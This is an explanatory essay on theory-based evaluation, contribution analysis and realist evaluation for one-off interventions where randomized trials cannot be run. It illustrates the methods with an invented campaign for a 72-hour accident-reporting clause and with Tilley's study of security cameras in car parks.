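# Theory-based evaluation and contribution analysis where randomized trials are not possible

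## Why some interventions cannot be tested by random assignment

Theory-based evaluation assesses whether a policy, programme or campaign had an effect by checking the steps through which it should have worked. Evaluators use it mostly where they cannot run an experiment, such as on a law that passes once, an aid programme that covers a whole country, or a decade of work to build up a new branch of research. The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide for people who evaluate the EU's regional spending, traces the idea through about forty years of scholarship, beginning with a work from 1967.

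Governments now treat theory-based evaluation as a standard method. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, its central guidance on policy evaluation, describes an impact evaluation as an objective test of what changed, by how much, and how much of the change was due to the intervention. It lists theory-based approaches as one way to do this, alongside experiments and quasi-experiments, which imitate experiments without random assignment. According to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the latest revision added a section on policies for particular places, where an evaluator may have only one town or region to study.

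### What a randomized trial supplies

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. The economist Howard White wrote this as impact = Y1 − Y0, a formula that DFID's *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012) quotes. Y is the outcome of interest, such as the number of infections in a district. Y1 is its value with the intervention, and Y0 is its value without it. If the district received the intervention, an evaluator can observe Y1 but not Y0, which is called the counterfactual. To use the formula, the evaluator has to find a substitute for Y0.

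Suppose an evaluator runs a randomized trial by randomly selecting 100 of 200 clinics to receive a new programme and leaving the other 100 as they are. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be similar on average in staff, patients and everything nobody thought to measure. The average outcome in the untreated clinics therefore estimates Y0, the outcome the treated clinics would have had on average without the programme. A statistical test shows how large a difference between the groups chance alone could produce. The trial gives an average result and does not reveal what would have happened in any one clinic, so it would be useless with only two clinics.

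In a report for Britain's former Department for International Development (DFID), a team led by the evaluator Elliot Stern listed the conditions under which a randomized trial works best. There should be one main cause and one main effect of interest, a control group that the intervention does not reach, and enough units for statistical analysis. The people who commission the trial should be interested in one particular intervention in one place, and care more about whether it worked than how. The officials who commissioned the report cited a suggestion that only 5 per cent of aid programmes suit a randomized trial, but they named no source and acknowledged that the figure might be too low.

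### An invented case: the 72-hour clause

In an invented case, a policy institute campaigns for 18 months for one clause in a state bill. The clause requires regulated operators to report serious accidents within 72 hours. The institute briefs legislators and circulates draft wording. The bill passes with the clause in it, and the institute tells its funders that it won.

Other people could offer rival explanations, which are accounts of how the outcome came about without the intervention. Committee staff may have already drafted such a clause and would have included it anyway. A publicised accident may have forced legislators to act, or a larger coalition may have won the clause without needing the institute's help.

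### The features that rule a trial out

A campaign for a clause in a bill cannot be tested by random assignment if one legislature votes on the bill once, because an evaluator cannot assign the campaign to half of a decision. Evaluators call this a "small n" problem. *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) defines it as having too few units of assignment for a statistical analysis of what difference the intervention made. The clause may bind thousands of operators, but the legislature's decision is still the only unit of assignment.

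The clause also applies to every operator in the state. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) lists interventions aimed at an entire population among the reasons evaluators have to look beyond comparison groups. Other states make a poor control group because there are few of them, they differ in party control and industry, and their legislators read one another's bills, so the campaign may influence them too. If the legislature had phased the clause in county by county, an evaluator could have tested whether fast reporting reduces accidents, but not whether the institute got the clause adopted.

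DFID notes that overlapping interventions make it hard to tell which cause produced which effect. It is harder still because the actors respond to each other. If the institute had not worked on the bill, the coalition might have assigned two more people to it. In *Models of Causality and Causal Inference*, the background paper to the DFID report, Barbara Befani describes the same problem among people whom a programme turns away. They find another route to the same result, so the comparison shows no effect even though the programme did produce the result for those who took part.

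Delayed results add to the difficulty. According to the DFID report, some results of development programmes "will only become clear to policy-makers still to be born". Even over shorter periods, the date of measurement can determine whether a programme appears to have worked. The report cites the development scholar Michael Woolcock's observation that change follows different paths over time. Efforts to empower a marginalised group may make things worse before they make them better. In other cases, nothing changes for years, and then a new group wins an election and change comes all at once. A campaign for a clause seems to follow this second path, and an evaluator who measured success in month 17 would have found none.

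Opponents also adapt. Woolcock's example is a survey that tracks public spending to expose corruption, which may work well at first but become less effective as those in power find other ways to misuse the money. Operators who lose the vote on the clause can lobby afterwards for a narrow definition of "serious". Campaigners adapt too, which undermines a trial because the treatment being tested is supposed to stay the same from place to place. An institute could make the experiment better by giving every legislator the same briefing for 18 months, whatever happened in the capitol, but this would probably weaken its campaign.

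Funders also often commission the evaluation after the intervention has been delivered, when it is too late for random assignment. Sometimes it would be wrong to withhold the intervention from anyone.

An evaluator can still randomize part of the work. The institute could send its briefing to a random half of the legislators and see who signs on as a sponsor. DFID notes that strong causal claims are easier to make about narrow interventions, but that an evaluator who splits a programme into testable parts may miss what the parts do together. If the briefing matters only because a witness from the institute testified the week before, a trial of the briefing alone will not show why it worked.

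### "How much was due to us?" and "Were we among the causes?"

A funder can ask the institute how much of a change was due to its intervention, or whether the intervention was among the causes and how it contributed. Answering the first question requires an attribution claim, which says that the change, or a stated share of it, was due to the intervention, as measured against a counterfactual. The second requires only a contribution claim, that the intervention was one of the causes that together produced the outcome.

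The attribution question sometimes has no sensible answer, even though it sounds like the more rigorous one. Befani imagines pupils who do well only if they have books, good teachers, incentives to work and regular attendance. If any one is missing, performance drops from high to low. An evaluator who tests the four one at a time will credit each with the entire improvement, and the shares will add up to 400 per cent. The clause may be a similar case. Perhaps the accident made legislators willing to act, the institute had workable wording ready that week, and neither would have been enough without the other. The accident would then be part of the same causal package as the institute's work, a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, rather than a rival explanation.

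The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, guidance for federal evaluators, gives the example of an allowance that encourages nurses to work in rural areas. The allowance's success may also depend on employment rates in nursing, the areas themselves and the nurses' backgrounds. When several causes may be involved, the Secretariat advises evaluators to try to understand contribution rather than prove attribution.

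Evaluators who switch questions still have to address the counterfactual. The DFID report gives the example of a campaign to influence a government budget, where the evaluator must establish, among other things, whether the other factors would have been enough without the campaign. Because there is no control group, the evidence has to come from inside the case. If evaluators skip the counterfactual question, almost anyone who attended a hearing can claim to have contributed.

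Evaluators have not agreed on which question they should answer. White and Phillips found considerable consensus on method where there are many units, but none where there are few. British guidance still uses the term "attribution" even when the approach is theory-based. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, wants funders to replace "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" in most of their commissions. He teaches a course in contribution analysis, so he has an interest in the change, but he also gives a telling example. In a Dutch programme that funded advocacy, most of the organisations reported counts, such as the number of laws their coalitions had changed. An official at the Dutch evaluation office said that he would rather have learned how the advocacy unfolded and what got in its way. A count of changed laws doesn't answer the attribution question either, because it shows only that the laws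 changed.

### Four ways of inferring a cause

The disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes something a cause. Befani and the DFID report distinguish four, and an evaluator of the clause would look for different evidence under each.

The regularity approach infers that one thing causes another when the second occurs wherever the first does. It goes back to David Hume, and John Stuart Mill refined it in 1843. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* recounts that philosophers have largely moved on to counterfactuals since David Lewis criticised the approach in 1973, but Befani counts regression, the standard tool of social statistics, as an application of it. An evaluator using this approach would collect several hundred bills and check whether reporting clauses appear more often where somebody campaigned for them. Even a strong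 association would not show that campaigning produced the clauses. Institutes like to campaign where they expect to win, so a sympathetic legislature may be the cause of both.

Trials rely on the counterfactual approach, which compares two situations that are alike except that one contains both the cause and the effect and the other contains neither. This approach can also go wrong when a second cause would have produced the effect if the first had not, which philosophers call pre-emption. Befani retells a standard example. A man crossing a desert has two enemies. One makes a hole in his water bottle, and the other, unaware of this, poisons the water. The water drains away and the man dies of thirst. Without the hole he would have died of poison, so a comparison with and without the hole finds no difference in whether he dies, even though the hole killed him. Likewise, if the coalition would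 have carried the clause had the institute failed, the comparison finds that the institute made no difference, even if its own wording and allies got the clause through. A historian of the bill would reject that conclusion, but it may well be the right one for a funder deciding where the next grant should go.

Configurational causation attributes an outcome to a combination of conditions rather than a single cause. The evaluator codes a set of comparable cases for whether each condition was present and looks for the combinations that go with the outcome, usually through qualitative comparative analysis. For the clause, the evaluator might code a dozen state bills for a recent accident, a coalition, an existing staff draft and an institute's campaign. The approach allows for several routes to the same result, and for a cause that matters only as part of a particular combination, which the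 philosopher John Mackie called an "INUS condition". It identifies the conditions but doesn't show the order in which they arose or how they affected one another.

In the generative approach to causation, the evaluator looks for the mechanism, the process by which the cause produces its effect. In the desert example, this means an autopsy, which finds signs of thirst and no poison. According to DFID, the approach needs only one case, provided the evaluator has good access to several sources of data about it, so most methods for one-off interventions build on it. It is weak at estimating the size of an effect and depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. On the World Bank's Development Impact blog, Howard White pointed to psychological research showing that people attribute change to persons more readily than to circumstances, and that they take credit for success but blame failure on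 other factors. An institute explaining its own victory is prone to both errors. TASO's *How do small n impact evaluations work?*, guidance from a British centre for evidence on higher education, therefore asks evaluators to set out alternative hypotheses alongside their own theory and collect evidence that could count against it.

### How evaluators would examine the clause

Evaluators have turned these ideas into working methods. An evaluator using a theory of change, a written account of how activities should lead to outcomes, would ask the institute to write down each step from the first briefing to the final vote, along with the assumptions behind it, and then check which steps took place. A realist evaluator would focus more on the people who voted for the clause than on the clause as a whole. They would ask whether the briefing changed members' minds or helped those who already agreed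 justify their votes, and whether it would have done either before the accident.

In general elimination methodology, the evaluator lists every plausible explanation for the clause and looks for the traces each would have left, such as a staff draft dated before the institute's first meeting. In process tracing, the evaluator also asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the institute had made no difference. A warm letter from the bill's sponsor counts for little, because sponsors tend to thank everyone involved. Befani and Mayne make the same point about praise from anyone with a stake in a project. A committee file in which the institute's unusual phrasing replaces the staff's own would count for much more.

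Contribution analysis is a stepwise method developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne. The evaluator assembles an account of how the institute contributed to the result, finds the links that a sceptic would attack, and gathers new evidence on them. Evaluators who specialise in advocacy often cannot wait for a vote, so they look for interim outcomes, which are changes that should come before the final one, such as a new ally on the committee. Some also judge how well the campaigners understood the politics, since a campaign's success can depend on lucky timing as well as skill.

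## How a theory of change is written and tested

In 1967 the sociologist Edward Suchman wrote that a programme can fail for two reasons. Staff may never carry out the planned activities, or they may carry them out without the desired effect. Carol Weiss, an American evaluator, took the idea further in 1972 with a diagram of a programme in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve their reading. The diagram showed several routes from the visit to the reading scores. Teachers might learn about the family's culture and teach in terms the child understands. Parents might learn what the school expects and help with homework. A visit might also reveal a health problem that was holding the child back. Weiss (1997), in *Theory-Based Evaluation: Past, Present, and Future*, recalls that she urged evaluators to collect data on these links.

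In the 1980s Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi argued that a programme's theory should come from social science, because a string of steps can sound logical and still be wrong. Weiss and a student searched informally for published studies and inspected about thirty. Many of the evaluators had not even collected data on the central parts of the theories they described. For instance, the designers of one early childhood programme expected better thinking skills to lead to confidence, then motivation, then success at school, but its evaluators did not track those steps.

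By 2007, many funders required applicants to submit a theory of change or a diagram of one, according to Patricia Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation: Reflections Ten Years On*. Cieslik and Leeuwis report that many development donors now do the same. The submissions vary a great deal. In *Useful Theory of Change Models*, Mayne (2015) found little agreement on what a theory of change should contain beyond a broad outline.

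### Working back from the outcome

An evaluator can write a theory of change by starting with the final outcome and asking what would have to happen just before it. They repeat the question until they reach something the organisation does itself. The steps are drawn as a chain of boxes linked by arrows, which evaluators call a logic model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes a theory of change as the story of what should happen in the arrows.

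An arrow in a theory of change should state the mechanism that links an activity to its outcome, but writers can easily describe the activity again instead. In Weiss's example, a counselling programme is followed by a fall in pregnancies. The counselling is the activity, and the mechanism may be the knowledge women gain, greater confidence in their relationships, or a weaker taboo against family planning. Counting counselling sessions will not show which of these happened. Realist evaluators also ask where each mechanism operates, and record the answers as context-mechanism-outcome statements.

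Every arrow depends on assumptions. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), Mayne divided these assumptions into two types in a paper published after his death. A cause-effect assumption is the belief that one step causes the next, for example that reading the institute's briefing persuades a legislator that accident reports arrive too late. A causal link assumption is an event or condition that the link needs, or almost always needs, to work, such as the legislator trusting the institute.

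Mayne tested whether one step caused the next by checking causal link assumptions, the conditions a link needs to work. It is easier to find out whether a legislator trusted the institute than whether the briefing changed her mind. But checking these conditions works better for rejecting a link than for confirming one. A match cannot light a fire without oxygen, so finding no oxygen rules out the match, but finding oxygen shows only that the match could have lit the fire. For each link, the evaluator should also write down what they would expect to see if one step had not caused the next.

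### A five-link theory for the clause

In the clause example, working back from the final vote to the institute's briefings gives five links.

| Link | What the link needs | What would show it broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The institute sends its briefing and draft wording, so committee members and staff read them | The documents arrive before the staff settle the text | Nobody who worked on the bill had seen the briefing |
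| 2. They read the documents, so they come to believe that accident reports arrive too late | Readers trust the institute | The same people were calling for faster reports before the campaign began |
| 3. They believe this, so one of them proposes the clause | A member has a reason to spend time on this issue rather than another | The member who proposed the clause did so at a party leader's request and had no view on it |
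| 4. A member proposes the clause, so the committee adds it to the bill | The chair allows a vote and the operators cannot block it | The committee rejects the proposal, and the clause enters the bill later by another route |
| 5. The committee adds the clause, so the legislature passes the bill with the clause in it | Nobody trades the clause away in the final negotiations | Negotiators drop the clause and the larger coalition gets it restored |

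Because the clause did pass, a broken link here would mean that it got into the law some other way.

### Making the theory robust

Mayne thought that evaluators rarely challenged a theory of change (ToC) enough before using it. His *Theory of Change Analysis*, in the Canadian Journal of Program Evaluation (2017), sets out twelve criteria for a robust one. Half of them concern structure. Readers should be able to follow the theory, and Mayne's rule of thumb was that with more than 13 boxes "you may have a mess instead of a ToC". Its terms should be clear, and its steps should come in a logical order and on a realistic timetable. Each assumption should be necessary, or nearly so, and independent of the others. The rest concern plausibility. The people involved should broadly agree on the theory, and evaluators should be able to measure its main results and assumptions. The assumptions should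 be likely to hold, and to continue to hold after the intervention ends. Each step, together with the assumptions that link it to the next, should be enough to produce the next step. The effort put into the intervention should be in proportion to what it aims to achieve.

He tried the criteria on a theory he had already published, about a programme that taught mothers to feed their children better. He expected few surprises but found that one assumption repeated the result it was supposed to explain. The theory also assumed that mothers decide what children eat and that husbands and mothers-in-law would support the change. He suggested offering the sessions to whole households instead.

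The same exercise exposes a weakness in link 3 of the clause theory. Legislators believe many things that they never turn into amendments, so belief alone is probably not enough. The evaluator could add the publicised accident as a condition for the link. But a theory can meet all twelve criteria and still be false. Agreement is an especially weak sign of truth, since everyone at the institute may agree that briefings change votes and be wrong.

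Many interventions have more than one pathway. The institute might also have supplied the coalition with data and introduced injured workers to journalists. BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne* explains that Mayne recommended an overview of the whole intervention in such cases, with a more detailed theory for each pathway nested inside it. The evaluator can then reject one pathway and keep another. But if the briefings turn out to have gone unread, the institute can credit the journalists instead, so the theory needs to state which observations would count against each pathway.

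### Delivery failure and theory failure

Suppose instead that the legislature had passed the bill without the clause. The institute's funders could learn what went wrong by finding which step in the chain failed. If the institute sent its briefing to the wrong committee, delivery failed, but its theory that such briefings persuade legislators remains untested, and a better-run campaign might still work. If the right people read the briefing and remained unconvinced, the theory failed, and sending more copies would probably waste money.

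The dividing line is between what the organisation does and how other people respond, and a single link can include both. If the institute sent the documents to the right people in good time and the recipients never opened them, the staff did their job but were wrong about what legislators read. Some links also break because of outside events. A new committee chair might block the vote in month 17, and the evaluator would then have to judge whether the institute should have planned for that.

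Both kinds of failure can occur in one programme. Weiss describes Cohen and Rice's (1995) evaluation of a programme that tried to prevent teenage drug use by involving parents. Many parents were hard to engage, which was a failure of delivery. Those who did attend did not believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they did not monitor the friendships. This was a failure of theory, which better recruitment would not have fixed.

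Evaluators can distinguish poor delivery from a faulty theory only if they measure people's responses as well as the activities. In a study of a heart-health programme for schoolchildren, McGraw and colleagues (1996) compared how fully teachers had taught the course with what pupils knew about diet and intended to eat. The programme's designers expected it to work by changing psychosocial factors, but Weiss points out that the published evaluation did not examine whether those factors had changed. If the pupils' intentions had stayed the same after a full course, the evaluators could have ruled out poor delivery but would not have known which part of the theory was wrong.

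### Why an unbroken chain does not prove a cause

Weiss hoped that if evaluators could show every small step from an activity to its outcome, they would have causal attribution "for all practical purposes". She conceded that this would not rule out every threat to validity. One threat is that something else caused several of the steps.

Suppose an accident makes the news in month nine of the institute's campaign. Alarmed committee members look for something to read and find the institute's briefing on their desks. They then propose a clause that they would have proposed anyway, so the briefing changed nothing. An evaluator would still find that every event in the theory happened in the right order: the institute sent the briefing, members read it, members favoured faster reporting, and the clause moved from the committee into law.

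Rogers found that many evaluators stop at this point, checking whether each box happened but leaving the arrows untested. She suggests using differences in delivery and context to test hypotheses about the arrows. In the clause example, the evaluator could compare members who had read the briefing before the accident with those who had not. If only the early readers had moved towards the clause by month eight, the accident could not explain their shift. But members who read a briefing on accident reporting when nobody was talking about accidents were probably already interested in the subject.

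In *The False Choice Between Theory-Based Evaluation and Experimentation*, Thomas Cook (2000) considers theory-based evaluation useful for planning programmes and as an addition to experiments, but rejects it as an alternative to them. In the example of the clause, randomizing who receives the briefing would test only the first two links in the theory of change.

Confidence in the whole chain also falls as links are added. If an evaluator is 80 per cent confident in each of five links, and the doubts are independent, their confidence in the whole chain should be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A more detailed theory gives the evaluator more places to look for a broken link, but it also contains more claims that have to be true.

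### Theories written after the result

Evaluators often write the theory after the intervention has run. Mayne accepted this, and said they would then need to reconstruct a theory or revise an earlier one to match how people now think the intervention worked. But an evaluator who already knows the outcome can choose steps that lead to it. If they base the theory on interviews with people who succeeded, then cite the same interviews as confirmation, no answer in those interviews could have counted against the theory.

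Revision causes the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, an interview may suggest that the sponsor never read the briefing but heard the institute's witness at a hearing, so the evaluator changes "briefing" in link 1 to "testimony". The new version may well be true, but the same interview cannot also be used to test it. *Surfacing as well as testing elliptical assumptions* (2023) warns that a newly discovered ingredient of a programme's success may be a "just-so story", a compelling but inaccurate explanation, and recommends testing it separately.

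The evaluator could test whether the testimony mattered by working out what else should be true if it did, then looking at evidence they have not yet seen. For example, the sponsor's drafts should change after the hearing and include a point that only the witness made. Keeping dated copies of the theory also helps. A campaign that adapts will need new versions, and the dates let a reader check which predictions the evaluator made before knowing the answer.

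### Whether evaluators can do this properly

In 2001 the American evaluator Daniel Stufflebeam wrote that there was little to recommend theory-based evaluation, because "doing it right is usually not feasible" and failed attempts could do harm. Rogers takes this as a question of whether an evaluation can realistically be expected to produce a good theory. She replies that evaluators can draw on existing research, ask the people a programme serves how they think it works, and test competing accounts against the data. In Mayne's experience, checking a theory against his criteria takes hours rather than days.

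These replies show that evaluators can write a decent theory at a reasonable cost, but testing it costs much more. Nielsen and Lemire quote Delahais and Toulemonde, who had used contribution analysis in several evaluations and said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Stufflebeam therefore seems right about any plan to test every link. Weiss suggested instead picking one or two central but doubtful assumptions and testing them across many programmes. For the clause, the evaluator might concentrate on whether briefings persuade legislators, but should not then report that the whole theory has been confirmed.

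Evaluators can sometimes reasonably ignore the theory altogether. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a commentary on Weiss's work, gives the example of a reviewer who can find that one of two cars performs better without opening the bonnet. An evaluator of the clause can't make this kind of comparison because there is only one vote to study.

### Theories of change with no theory in them

An economist writing for 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, argues that Chen and Rossi's call to use social science still goes largely unmet. The economist complains that people draw a causal chain, add some assumptions and call it a theory, when a real theory is an explanation that researchers have tested repeatedly and can use to make predictions.

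Farmer field schools teach small farmers better methods, and their designers expected graduates to pass these on to their neighbours. An economist would expect otherwise, because the graduates would be giving away an advantage to their competitors. A systematic review by 3ie found better outcomes for farmers who attended but no evidence of them for those who did not. This fits the economic prediction, though the neighbours may also have found the methods hard to learn second-hand.

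Rogers criticises health campaigns that rely on the discredited idea that knowledge changes attitudes and so changes behaviour. The clause theory is open to the same criticism, because its first three links make much the same claim about legislators. Mayne's remedy was to build theories around COM-B, a model from behavioural research in which people act only when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. Here, the institute's draft wording gave members the capability to propose a clause, the bill gave them the opportunity, and the accident may have given them the motivation.

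## Realist evaluation: what works, for whom and in what circumstances

A legislator who ignored the institute's briefing in month three might have read it closely in month ten, after the accident. *Realistic Evaluation*, published in 1997 by the British sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, sets out a method built around such differences. They argued that a programme offers people resources or opportunities, and that its effect comes from what people decide to do with them, which depends on their circumstances.

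Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, compare two ways of protecting teeth. Fluoride in the water supply works on everyone who drinks it, whereas publicity about brushing twice a day works only on people who notice, accept and act on the advice. Others forget it, find it patronising or go on eating sugar. Most social programmes, like the publicity, depend on how people respond, so a realist evaluator asks who responded, in what circumstances and why.

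### Context, mechanism and outcome

A realist evaluator writes each hypothesis as a context-mechanism-outcome statement. The mechanism is how people respond to what the programme offers. The context is whatever affects that response, which may be a relationship or a rule as well as a place. The outcome is usually a pattern, since most programmes help some people more than others and have unintended effects. One statement for the clause would be that members of a committee already worried about accidents (context) use the institute's draft wording because it saves them writing their own (mechanism), and one of them proposes the clause (outcome).

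A single activity can set off several mechanisms. Pawson and Tilley give the example of a school breakfast club. The food may help children concentrate, or the club may get them into school before they can play truant. It may also give them time to plan misbehaviour. If marks improve, another school that wants to copy the club needs to know which mechanism was responsible, because the food would not help pupils who already eat well at home.

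### Cameras in car parks

In *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, Tilley (1993) applied these ideas to security cameras in six places in England. A camera can't physically stop anyone from stealing a car, so he listed nine ways it might reduce theft. Five appear below, each with the pattern it should produce.

| How cameras might reduce car crime | What the evaluator should then see | What Tilley found |
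|---|---|---|
| Police arrest thieves seen on camera | Enough arrests to account for the fall in crime | Very few arrests overall, and none in Lewisham or Bradford |
| Operators send guards to suspicious activity | Crime falls only where guards or police are close by | Crime fell in Bradford, where guards were not close at hand |
| Drivers feel safer, so more of them use the car park, and their coming and going puts thieves off | Use rises, with little effect in car parks that fill up in the morning and empty in the evening | Daytime use in Hull rose by about 9 per cent, too little to explain the fall in crime |
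| Signs about the cameras remind drivers to lock their cars | Cars in the cameras' blind spots are as safe as the rest | No figures |
| Thieves fear arrest | Crime falls without arrests, then rises again as thieves learn how small the risk is | Crime fell without arrests, and the effect faded in Hartlepool |

Tilley could rule out arrests as the mechanism with some confidence, because recorded car crimes in Lewisham fell from 24 to 6 between the same months of 1990 and 1991 even though the pictures were too poor to identify anyone. He had more trouble choosing among the remaining mechanisms, since the figures were consistent both with thieves being scared off and with drivers taking more care.

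A leisure centre in Wolverhampton had one camera, which covered the car park during opening hours and the roof after closing time. Before the centre installed it, 17 of 22 car crimes with a known time took place before 8 p.m., compared with only 5 of 13 afterwards. Thieves who watched the camera would have moved to the late evening, but it is hard to see why drivers who had learned to lock their cars would cause such a shift. However, 13 crimes are very few, and Tilley presented his conclusions about thieves' fear of arrest as promising conjectures.

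Tilley had to find out whether the cameras had worked before he could ask how, and for this he used ordinary comparisons. In Hull, car thefts fell by 89 per cent in the car park and by 6 per cent in the city centre. Such comparisons can mislead. If a council installs cameras after an unusually bad year, crime would probably have fallen anyway. The Bradford car park also had better lighting and newly painted walls, which may have deterred thieves.

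A later review from Britain's Policing and Reducing Crime Unit concluded that cameras work best against vehicle crime in car parks and have little or no effect in city centres or on public transport. This supports Pawson and Tilley's view that the same measure works in some contexts and fails in others, but it does not show which difference between a car park and a city centre matters.

### From a first theory to a better one

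The evaluator starts by collecting theories about how the programme works. Pawson and Tilley recommend interviewing its designers and staff, and reading programme documents and earlier research. Staff are especially useful because they have seen the programme succeed with some people and fail with others.

In a realist interview, the evaluator tells the respondent the theory and asks them to correct it. Pawson and Tilley argue that respondents always try to guess what an interviewer wants to know, so the interviewer may as well tell them. An evaluator of the clause might tell a committee aide, "We think the draft wording mattered because you had no time to write your own." The aide might reply that the committee had plenty of time but no idea how to define a serious accident. A busy or polite aide might just agree, but the evaluator can reduce that risk by also presenting a rival theory and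 asking for evidence that can be checked, such as a dated draft.

Next, the evaluator compares groups and places to see whether the theory explains who benefited. Pawson and Tilley describe a study by Duguid of a higher education course in Canadian prisons. He compared the share of men who stayed out of prison with the share expected from a standard statistical prediction. Among men with serious convictions and troubled backgrounds, 69 per cent of those aged 16 to 21 stayed out, against a predicted 43 per cent. The figures were 41 against 43 for those aged 22 to 25, and 89 against 47 for those over 35. Duguid suggested that the course sheltered the youngest from the prison's macho culture and gave the oldest a last chance, while men in their twenties had a criminal reputation to keep up.

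These explanations are plausible, but Duguid thought of them after seeing the figures, which came from one of dozens of such comparisons. With that many comparisons, some groups will do well by chance. Pawson and Tilley accept that the explanations were hypotheses still in development, which Duguid later examined with further comparisons and interviews.

Comparing places can also help explain contradictory results. When American cities required police to arrest people for domestic violence, the effects varied. Tilley's *Introduction*, a later essay on evaluating crime prevention, suggests that arrest makes some people ashamed and others angry, depending on their social conditions. An average across the cities would hide both reactions.

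Finally, the evaluator revises the theory and tests it again, on the same programme or a similar one. According to the European Commission, realist evaluators prefer to say that they refine a theory rather than test it, because their aim is to improve it, not to accept or reject it. This suits a programme that will run again, but it suits a funder of the clause campaign less well, because an evaluator who only refines the theory will never conclude that the institute made no difference.

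Pawson and Tilley would say that it depends if asked simply whether an intervention worked. They consider a mechanism responsible for an outcome when it "makes sense of" the pattern better than the alternatives the evaluator has examined. They concede that the list of alternatives is endless and advise evaluators to examine as many as they can.

### The dispute over realist trials

According to TASO's *Realist evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley originally objected to experiments because reducing a programme to variables and controlling for differences between groups strips out its context. They also objected to using the medical trial as a model, in which researchers use placebos and blinding to keep patients' beliefs from affecting the result. People's beliefs are part of how a social programme works, so evaluators should study them rather than screen them out.

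Bonell and colleagues, who propose realist randomized trials, reject this conclusion but agree that evaluators should study how, why and for whom an intervention works. They quote an earlier proposal by Blackwood and colleagues, in which a trial would establish whether an intervention can have an effect when all else is equal, and a realist evaluation how context changes that effect.

Suppose researchers randomly assign an anti-bullying course to half of 100 schools. They could also ask pupils how they responded to it and compare its effect in strict and relaxed schools. Bonell and colleagues therefore seem right that an evaluator can study mechanisms within a trial. But the researchers did not randomly assign strictness. If the course works better in strict schools, the reason may be that those schools also have more experienced teachers, so the evaluator would still have to reason about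 mechanisms as Tilley did.

A case that Pawson and Tilley use to promote their approach shows why a comparison group matters. Thieves in a district of Charlotte, North Carolina, were stealing appliances from newly built houses. Clarke and Goldstein helped the police persuade 12 builders to install plug-in appliances only after the buyers moved in. Thefts of these appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per 100 houses among the builders who took part, and from 4.1 to 1.8 among 47 builders who did not.

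On those figures alone, most trial researchers would conclude that waiting made no difference. Pawson and Tilley see some evidence that thieves came to expect less from new houses in general, which protected the other builders too. Thefts rose slightly in the city's other police districts, which fits their account, but something else that changed in that one district could also explain the difference. A trial that randomized whole districts might have settled the matter, but one that randomized builders could not have, because the benefit may have spread from one builder to another.

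By 2004 Pawson and Tilley were willing to use evidence from studies of any design, so the two sides are closer than their early arguments suggest. The dispute also matters less for the clause, because there is only one decision to study.

### When there is only one case

Tilley could compare six places and Duguid several age groups. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation describes a property-marking scheme to deter burglars in which the researcher chose the context herself. She picked three isolated villages, where burglars could not easily move on to other targets. An evaluator of a one-off intervention has to find variation somewhere else.

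Differences among legislators can help show how the briefing worked. If it persuaded people, views should have shifted most among readers who had no earlier opinion on accident reporting. If it saved them work, members who already favoured the clause and had few staff should have copied the briefing's wording most closely. If it gave nervous members a respectable reason to vote for something they already wanted, members with many operators in their districts should have quoted it most. These patterns can coexist, and on a committee of perhaps a dozen members, one or two unusual people could produce any of them.

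The evaluator can also compare different times, such as before and after the accident, or different requests. If the institute asked for four clauses and got one, the evaluator may learn from the three failures what its briefings could not do without an accident in the news. The *Supplementary Guide* reports that a British government department found realist evaluation effective for a scheme in the electricity market, where there were too few firms for an experiment. Evaluators could still compare how different types of organisation made decisions.

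Past cases are another substitute. Pawson reviewed five schemes that published information about poor performance or wrongdoing, including hospital death rates, households that had not paid a local tax, and the car models stolen most often. The car index seemed to work best. Ford made six of the seven ranges listed as high-risk in 1992 and quickly improved their security. Pawson attributed this to a combination of five conditions, including that Ford had a reputation to protect and that buyers could easily choose another make, whereas patients cannot easily choose another hospital.

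An evaluator of the clause could study earlier campaigns for reporting rules in the same way and check whether the conditions for success were present this time. But with five conditions and only five cases, an explanation can fit well by chance. Even a reliable pattern from past campaigns would show only that briefings can work in such conditions, so the evaluator would still need evidence that this briefing did.

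### What counts as a mechanism

Realist evaluators disagree about what "mechanism" means, although the term is central to their method. Lacouture, Breton and colleagues (2015), in *The concept of mechanism from a realist approach*, searched for work on public health interventions that used the term in the realist sense. They found 2,344 documents and kept 49. Pawson and his co-authors had described several features of mechanisms over the years, such as being hidden and depending on people's reasoning, but none of these features appeared in all 49 documents. A few evaluators used "mechanism" for the programme's activities, and others struggled to separate mechanisms from context.

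Official guidance can be confusing too. The *Supplementary Guide* defines a mechanism as a programme's resources combined with a person's response to them, but its example labels the spark that makes gunpowder explode as the mechanism. The spark comes from outside, as a programme does, and the closest thing to a response is the powder's capacity to explode.

Lacouture and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality, so their review cannot show how often the confusion leads to wrong findings. It could do so when an evaluator records "the institute briefed members" as the mechanism, because this only describes the activity again, and no evidence about the members' reasoning could count against it. The confusion can also change the advice that follows from a finding. Suppose members acted on the briefing because they trusted the institute. An evaluator who treats trust as context would advise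 the next campaign to approach members who already trust the institute, while one who treats it as a response to the campaign would recommend spending a year building it.

Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded two projects, known as RAMESES, to produce quality and publication standards and training materials for realist research. Under the standards for reporting a realist evaluation, authors should describe the theory they started with, explain their methods, link their findings to contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, and show how the findings changed the theory.

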